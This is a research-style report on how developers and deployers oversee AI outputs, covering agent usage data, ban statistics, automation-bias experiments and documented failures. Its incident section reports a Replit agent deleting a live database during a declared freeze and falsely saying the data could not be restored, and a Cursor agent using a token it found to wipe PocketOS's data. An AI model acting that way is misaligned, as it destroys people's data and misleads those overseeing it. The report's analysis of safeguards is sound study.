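Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the company gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some may be changing a default setting they never liked.

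Interruptions are also only a rough measure of how often people catch mistakes, because people interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, gives a more sceptical reading, that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

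On the API, people were less involved in more complex tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If an agent takes 300 steps and each approval takes 20 seconds, the user spends 100 minutes approving them.

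Anthropic concludes that it is too early for rules to prescribe particular forms of oversight. In its view, requiring a person to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommends asking whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

The evidence supports part of this conclusion. Many users abandon step-by-step approval when they can, so an instruction that depends on it will probably fail in long tasks. But Anthropic did not compare how many harmful errors each method caught. It also sells agents, which are more useful to customers if they can work with fewer pauses. Nearly half of the API actions came from software engineering, where people can often test the result before using it. Anthropic notes that checking may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance.

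The study estimated that only 0.8% of API actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This supports the narrower rule of requiring approval only for irreversible actions, since it would interrupt about one action in 125. However, Claude classified the actions itself, and the share could be much higher for an agent that sends refusals to insurance customers all day.

Anthropic's usage policy still requires a qualified person to review every high-risk recommendation about an individual. This is consistent with the study if the policy covers decisions that can harm someone immediately, while most of the agent's actions are edits that a programmer can undo. The study's data end in early 2026, and several models have been released since then, so approval habits may have changed.

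### Enforcement figures

Anthropic began publishing enforcement figures with a small set of measures it chose itself, including banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The table's figures for bans and appeals come from Anthropic (2025) for late 2024, Anthropic (2025) for early 2025 and Anthropic (2026) for early 2026. The late 2025 figures come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a blog post that repeats the company's numbers.

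| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The totals alone don't show whether this reflects more misuse, better detection, more users or a few offenders opening huge numbers of accounts. They also combine bans for violating the usage policy with bans for violating other terms, such as the rules on which countries may use Claude. They don't show whether Anthropic has ever banned a company for skipping human review.

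The appeals give only a limited indication of how many bans were mistakes. In early 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals, compared with 4% in late 2024 and 3% in late 2025. The company may have made more mistakes, or it may have become more willing to correct them. Most banned users did not appeal, either because they accepted the decision or found it easier to open another account.

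Automated enforcement works well for detecting known child sexual abuse material. Of the 15,079 reports of such material Anthropic made in early 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. The comparison doesn't depend on how the person intended to use the image. Hash matching can't detect that someone skipped a review, because a skipped review has no fingerprint to compare.

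EU law requires some reporting and sets templates for it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows these templates, which should make it easier to compare with other companies' reports. But it covers only certain features of Claude.ai, so it does not describe how an insurer or landlord uses the API.

These records are most convincing when a company reports something inconvenient, as OpenAI did when it admitted that its length limits had little effect. They are weaker evidence that a company's preferred system works, because the same company writes the policy, detects and classifies violations, and decides which totals to publish. An independent auditor could check whether the totals match the company's logs, but would also need access to customers to find out whether anyone reviewed the model's outputs.

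### Approval for selected uses in 2026

OpenAI has brought back approval for a few uses. Its October 2025 policy already required approval for national security and intelligence work, and the November 2026 policy adds law enforcement. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says this part of the policy incorporates existing national security principles. The approval requirement for resellers is also new.

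OpenAI's new policy also lets selected partners apply for exceptions to some of its prohibitions. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and each approval covers only the partner, use and conditions that OpenAI reviewed. It may require written terms, which could specify who reviews an output and how long the reviewer has, because both parties know the use. National security and law enforcement customers must also preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force.

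Anthropic approves some users to work with fewer automatic blocks. Its models sometimes refuse legitimate security work because attackers could make the same request. Qualifying professionals can apply to the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three levels of access since October 2026. Anthropic has a similar programme for the life sciences. In April it had also given its strongest model to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand the verification programme.

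Anthropic explains that, by default, participants may use this access only for security work on their own organisation's systems and need separate approval to offer it to others. They must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, which has been difficult for organisations that do not allow retention. *Cyber Use Case*, an Anthropic application form, said these organisations were ineligible, while another version of Anthropic's guidance told API customers to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Some organisations with an exemption can now take part without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control.

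The 2026 programmes are much narrower than OpenAI's original review. They concentrate on uses where a malicious or careless customer could do great damage, and on resellers that control other people's access. In 2021, a company using OpenAI's API to build a tool for ranking tenants had to describe the tool and wait for approval, whereas today it can launch the same tool without telling OpenAI what the tool does.

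## Experiments and interviews on people told to oversee AI

Researchers can measure how often people catch mistakes by giving them deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they correct it. A developer can't learn this by approving a product before launch or monitoring its traffic. For the travel insurer, the measure is the share of errors that its reviewers catch.

People miss such errors partly because of automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. An instruction to review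 outputs mainly addresses errors of commission. If a model flags suspicious insurance claims and a clerk checks only those, nobody looks at any fraudulent claims the model missed.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, applied such findings to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He proposed requiring agencies to give evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Much of the evidence at the time concerned older prediction tools, such as risk scores for judges, but trials with language models have since tested part of his argument.

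### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

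Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Doctors with unaltered advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with them. These doctors therefore resisted many of the errors, or never opened the recommendation, but their training did not make them reliable reviewers.

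The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that wrong advice is worse than none. Part of the difference is help that the second group did not get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice lowered their accuracy below the baseline. In both studies, people knew they were taking part in research. A hospital would also be unlikely to use a model that was wrong half the time, and its doctors might be less alert if errors were rare.

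Doctors can also benefit a great deal from a model. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk summary from a Saudi university, credits training in AI with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. It appears to refer to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan. All 60 were trained before the comparison began, so the gain more likely reflects access to the model. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

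Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
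|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the readers had the mammogram in front of them, so a lack of information does not explain the drop in accuracy. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. Real products may reduce accuracy less, because the researchers chose both the error rate and the run of correct suggestions at the start.

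### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory tool

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

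One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Neither tool influenced individual choices much, since people picked the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. But the effect was large enough that people using the generic AI favoured men, while those deciding alone favoured women. Those using the fair AI favoured neither sex. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians.

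This qualifies the usual account of automation bias, because reviewers who mostly make their own decisions can still pass on a tool's discriminatory bias. Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as averse to algorithms. They also note that following either AI would have earned most participants more money, so participants had a financial reason to accept the biased advice. The tools were simple statistical models from 2023, and adding up numbers is not much like a real job.

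A later American experiment found that AI advice had a much stronger influence. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Participants mirrored the AI's racial bias even when it was moderate. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that people who rated the AI as poor still shifted their decisions by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions where the bias was severe. The two experiments differed in their participants, tasks and pay, so it is hard to tell why one group followed the advice so much more closely.

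### Teachers who could see the right answer

Relins and Birks argued that a reviewer must already know the right answer or work it out. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested a case where the answer is easy to work out. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it labelled each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. The fair mark was 8 for teachers who saw four correct answers and 2 for those who saw only one. The researchers randomly attributed the wrong mark to a colleague or to an AI grader and asked the teachers for their own mark.

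| Fair mark | Source of the 5/10 | Average distance from the fair mark after review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Colleague | 1.4 points |
| 8 | AI | 1.6 points |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.9 points |
| 2 | AI | 1.8 points |

Every mark started three points away from the fair one, and the teachers reduced this error in all four groups. But they removed only about half of it when the mark was too harsh, and less when it was too generous. With statistical controls, the AI label increased the remaining error by 22% for harsh marks and made no significant difference for generous ones.

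A pupil who deserved an 8 was therefore slightly less likely to get a fair correction if the teacher believed that an AI had marked the work. This matters for policies such as Anthropic's, which concentrate review on unfavourable decisions. The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. An instruction to choose a reviewer who is "good with AI" could select someone more likely to defer to it.

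Each teacher marked only one exercise, and nobody's grade depended on it. Several commented that they consider a pupil's illness or family circumstances, so some may have had reasons to depart from the "fair" mark. In real marking, nobody supplies a list of which answers are correct, so reviewers would probably find fewer errors.

### Warnings and accuracy ratings

The professionals in the European experiment received a warning about the generic AI and followed its advice anyway. The warning may still have made them follow the advice less often, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because every group that used the generic AI received the warning. A proper test would give everyone the same advice and vary only the warning.

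*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested whether cues could reduce doctors' over-reliance on a language model's advice. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw two cues: the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. The rating was based on the average judgement of three other language models. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

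The trial cannot show which cue helped. An upstream developer could easily supply the first, a single figure that is the same for every case. The second shows the doctor which cases need more attention, but the downstream developer would normally have to build software that sends each recommendation to other models. If those models made the same mistake, a green light would make the doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

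A model's explanation can also help reviewers, depending on its form. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats for doctors reading radiology cases. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the results, step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 improved accuracy by about 12 points compared with no AI. A list of possible diagnoses improved it by only 2.5 points, which was not clearly different from no AI. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A doctor can check step-by-step reasoning against the image, but may also be persuaded by a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis.

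### Changing what reviewers have to do

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 paid online workers to check ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. They asked some participants only to mark wrong figures and others to enter the correct values as well.

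People who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures than those who only marked errors, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, but this small advantage disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

The result points to a problem with the common advice to have overseers record every override and the reason for it. This makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A deployer could make the effort more equal by also requiring a short note for approvals, such as one citing the page that supports the recommendation.

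People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They corrected 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. A written standard evidently does not help much if the reviewer doesn't understand how to apply it. The participants were not accountants, and an expert would probably have done better.

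Beck and colleagues also offered some participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the top 10%, but this had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who were sceptical of it missed fewer errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

Such needless corrections can make the work worse. The blog post *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals in which stronger models produced better work, but the advantage disappeared once people reviewed it. Reviewers often edited the best outputs towards the average. A developer that requires people to review every output should therefore expect some good answers to get worse.

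Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for instance by having them record their own decision before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the kind of question people consider before reviewing an AI's work affects how much they overrely on it. In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and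 a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Combining the two kinds of question may have been no use or even harmful. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful than those about assumptions, so a company that chose its review procedure based on staff preference might choose a less effective one.

These experiments confirm Green's doubts about simply telling people to review, but also show that how a review is designed can improve its quality. The researchers wrote all the instructions themselves, and no published trial seems to have tested an upstream developer's wording, such as Anthropic's requirement to review a recommendation "meaningfully".

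### How programmers supervise agents

Experiments usually give people one output at a time. People who work with AI agents have far more to oversee, and they decide for themselves how to do it. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 programmers who used software agents at least weekly (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

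The programmers did four kinds of oversight work:

- **Setting limits in advance.** Some listed files that the agent must never delete, or maintained a file of standing instructions. Others used the default settings.
- **Planning with the agent.** They agreed on a design before the agent wrote any code, and divided large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately.
- **Watching the agent work.** Few did this, and those who did mostly glanced at the log. Some noticed trouble only because the agent was taking unusually long.
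- **Reviewing the result.** This was the kind they discussed most. It was tiring because they had not written the code themselves and had to reread it each time the agent changed something.

How much the programmers reviewed depended on the project. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations.

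Many took shortcuts because they had more code than they could read. They checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, despite findings such as Rein's. They skimmed summaries and lists of functions, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One programmer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code looked right, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go".

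That programmer would have met Databricks' condition, which requires a human to review generated code before it goes into production but does not require the reviewer to be able to recognise bad code.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This seems fair for a prototype, but it does not make the shortcuts safe in a hospital's prescription system. The study did not measure how many errors the programmers missed. It also covers experienced people at well-funded companies who gave their agents fairly small tasks, and agents now take on much longer ones. Anthropic's usage data partly support the findings, since experienced users of its coding agent approve fewer steps individually. The interviews also show that some oversight now happens before the agent starts, so a rule about reviewing outputs does not cover it.

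### Which conditions a developer can write down

People reviewed AI output better when they had relevant experience and could check it against something independent. The evidence on time and authority is weaker. None of these experiments randomly varied how much time people had. In Beck and colleagues' study, people who spent longer overall caught more errors after adjustment for other differences, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. They also cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's first suggestion when they had less time.

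All the participants in these experiments were free to reject the advice, so the experiments did not test reviewers who lack that authority. Gaudeul and colleagues' follow-up interviews with 13 professionals suggest that formal permission to reject advice may not be enough. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

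An upstream developer could write requirements for all four conditions, but it could fully supply none of them.

| Condition | What the developer could write | What only the deployer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The reviewer must be able to do the task without the model | A person with that skill, free to do the review |
| Time | Measure how long a proper check takes and limit the volume to match | The staff and the hours |
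| Independent information | Show the original records, and for serious decisions have the reviewer decide before seeing the output | The records, and a screen that shows them in that order |
| Authority | The reviewer may reject any output without needing permission | Managers who accept the delay and cost of a rejection |

Where the downstream developer controls the screen, it would have to design the tool so that people decide before they see the AI's output. A rental tool could prompt the letting agent for a first choice before showing the ranking. The travel insurer has too many claims to do this for each one, so it would have to use the method only for a sample or for the largest refusals.

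Upstream developers can tell deployers how the model fails across many uses, which deployers mostly don't know. Beck and colleagues' participants caught some kinds of error far more often than others, so the overall share of errors caught can hide a serious weakness. A developer could publish sets of realistic faulty outputs, sorted by type, such as invented facts, omissions and misapplied rules. The insurer could mix them into practice files and find out which types its own clerks miss. If the clerks caught nearly every invented receipt but few misread exclusions, the insurer would know that someone who understands the policy terms should check the refusals. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

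## Incidents in which downstream oversight failed

Outside experiments, nobody counts the errors that reviewers miss, and people usually learn of a failed review only when an opponent, a journalist or a customer finds the damage. Five incidents are documented well enough to reconstruct what went wrong. In two of them, professionals knew they had to check the output and didn't. In another two, a coding agent deleted live data before anyone could intervene. In the fifth, military researchers used a model whose licence banned military use.

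### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in New York, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal precedents. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about invented material, records that their filing cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the attorneys stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, also generated by ChatGPT. In June 2023 the judge fined the two attorneys and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion. He punished them for the original mistake, for failing as gatekeepers, and for then defending the fake cases.

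Today's usage policies would probably not have prevented this filing. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review legal documents intended for filing, and OpenAI requires a licensed professional's involvement in tailored legal advice, but licensed professionals prepared this filing. Neither policy mentions opening every cited decision in a legal database, which would have helped. Lawyers already had a duty to do that, and a court could punish them if they didn't.

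The programmer Simon Willison had expected the publicity to make other lawyers careful, an assumption he calls naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), a blog post about Charlotin's database. The database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases per quarter has fallen this year, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

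Some of the fall may be temporary, because Charlotin adds many decisions to the database late. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) counted 690 cases in mid-December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 944 of the cases now in the database date from before 2026, so he must have added many of them after that count. The figures for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

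Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Many of them probably have no legal training and have never read a usage policy, so it would be unfair to say they ignored a rule they knew. Even a professional may not realise that an instruction applies. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. According to the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. People who think they are using a search engine have little reason to look up an AI developer's rules on legal work.

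Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist and submitted a correction that only removed the quotation marks. The cases were real, but his inaccurate account of them remained. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had written rules on using AI and had given training to over 200 of its staff. The judge made him pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm. Software that only checks whether a case exists would not have flagged his filing.

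### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for penalising jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025, and the department published it.

Letters and emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* show that on 22 August a journalist asked the department about two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford had confirmed that neither book existed, although the report cited one of them on five pages. An article it cited also seemed not to exist, and the report gave the wrong title for a real one. The journalist had heard about the problems from an academic. Fortune (2025) identifies Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare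 law at Sydney University, as the person who alerted the media, and reports that Deloitte had also included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

The department had agreed to Deloitte using specific AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. The firm acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors and that staff had not followed its internal policy on telling clients about AI use. The department complained that Deloitte had told the finance ministry the cause but had told the department only that staff had transcribed the citations badly.

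Deloitte's revised report said the firm had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's general advice to review outputs before use would have covered the citations, but the stricter clauses for high-risk uses probably would not apply to such a report even today. Anthropic's clause concerns advice and decisions about individuals, and this report assessed a system. Formatting footnotes looks like clerical work, which may be why nobody at Deloitte treated it as needing an expert's review.

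Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary, and its chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report. The firm maintained that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected, a claim that deserves some caution because its fee was in dispute. The department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587 back, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. Deloitte's letter of 26 September described a new passage in the report's methodology about the agreed use of AI on code, but mentioned none about the citations.

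### Replit's agent and the live database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. SaaStr reports that after nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. Few developers could write a clearer instruction. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit's product had no setting to enforce it. Lemkin had also assumed that the test version of his app had its own database, but it shared one with the live version.

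The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback function that also covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent got this wrong because it could not read the documentation on backups. Lemkin was relying on the agent for information he needed to supervise it, and this nearly stopped him from recovering the data.

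Replit's chief executive announced changes within 72 hours. They included separate databases for development and live use, a planning-only mode for the agent, and one-click restoration. Replit also promised to compensate Lemkin, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they amounted to a real freeze.

Separating the databases still leaves some risk. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database, and changes to its structure, including deleted tables, reach the live database when the user publishes the app. The user is therefore still an important check, and has to notice a missing table before publishing.

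### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, one of its coding agents, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with a single command in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account that weekend titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It searched other files and found an access token, a kind of password for software, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. The token also gave full control over the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live data. The usual backups were in the same volume, and the most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday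 morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

Crane says both Cursor's rules and his own project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. Neither Cursor nor Railway asked for approval, so no one had a chance to refuse. Railway delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but the agent sent its command to an older interface that had no delay.

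Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens but concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious. The two accounts agree about the command, the excessive access and the missing delay, and their agreement is good evidence on these points because each party had reason to blame the other.

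The agent's "confession", which Crane quotes at length, is much weaker evidence. A model asked why it did something generates a plausible explanation, which may not match the actual cause. The same caution applies to SaaStr's description of an agent that "panicked" and lied.

Railway recovered the data within days and extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent had used. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted at the time that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement. Railway had not built or deployed the agent, so an oversight instruction from Anthropic to its customers would not have reached the company that fixed the problem.

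### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans military uses and espionage. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on a Llama model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's main research academy. They had trained the model further on 100,000 military dialogues to help with intelligence work, and hoped to extend it to command decisions. That November, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that Meta had told Reuters any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised.

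Once Meta had published the model's files, it could do little more than say that its licence banned their use in ChatBIT. The ban included no guidance on supervision, so the researchers who ignored it had no instructions from Meta about who should check ChatBIT's intelligence reports.

The incident clearly breached the terms, but it is unclear whether it caused harm. The paper did not state whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. A Meta vice president doubted that training on 100,000 dialogues could achieve much, although Meta had an interest in playing the matter down. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found that Chinese researchers thought Llama lacked enough military knowledge and Chinese-language data, and worked to correct this. These technical limits probably held them back more than the licence did.

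Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). AIhub (2024) reports that the exception also covered similar agencies in four allied countries. Meta kept the general ban in its Llama 4 terms, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces.

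Chinese military buyers have since turned to domestic models. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Meta's licence probably did not cause the change, because it had not stopped anyone before and Chinese models had become very good. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, still thought it very likely that the army's intelligence work used Meta's models among others.

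Keeping a model's files private doesn't solve the problem either. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from leading models developed by OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that mostly keep their models' files private (Baptista, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, 2026). The resulting systems are smaller and run on the researchers' own computers (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to detect some of the requests that produce such training data, but they cannot monitor the finished systems.

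American authorities face a similar problem in reverse. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models were already common across the American economy and that much of their use was hard to track.

### What would have prevented the harm

A clearer instruction to review the output would probably not have prevented any of the five incidents. Software safeguards would have been more likely to prevent four of them.

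| Incident | Safeguard in the software | Change by the user or customer |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Look up every citation and flag any that do not exist | Read each cited decision before filing |
| Deloitte | The same check for books and articles | Have a named expert check the references |
| Replit | Keep the agent away from live data | Test the app on copied data |
| PocketOS | Delay deletions and limit what each token can do | Keep tokens away from the agent and backups elsewhere |
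| ChatBIT | None that would last once the files were public | None that Meta could enforce |

Citation checks are the only safeguard in the table that an upstream developer could easily provide itself, by connecting its chatbot to catalogues and court records. Hicks describes free tools that the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers for checking legal work. Such tools reliably catch invented sources, but a person still has to read a real source to tell whether it supports the argument. Deloitte's report cited a real article, under the wrong title, for a point about modular software design. According to the journalist's email, the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

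The developer's wording could help with coding agents if it required a particular setup instead of careful review. Anthropic already requires independent limits on dangerous physical equipment, whatever the model's output. It could also forbid customers from giving an agent credentials that can permanently delete live data. Customers can check this before the agent starts, and Anthropic would not need to know whether the database contains car bookings or executives' names. Some customers would still break the rule by accident. PocketOS would have done so because Crane didn't know what his token could do.

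Other suppliers can enforce similar limits. Prisma, which makes database tools, reports that its software refuses the most destructive commands from AI agents until a person consents. This safeguard works only if the agent uses the software and the software recognises it as an agent. At PocketOS, the agent bypassed Railway's safer tools by sending its command directly.

All five uses were of a known type. Lawyers do research, consultants write reports, and Replit and Cursor sell their agents for programming. Meta had named military use in its policy. The setting was harder to foresee in the PocketOS case, because Anthropic could not know that a powerful token was stored in an unrelated file or that the backups shared a volume with the data. Replit, by contrast, had designed the shared database itself.

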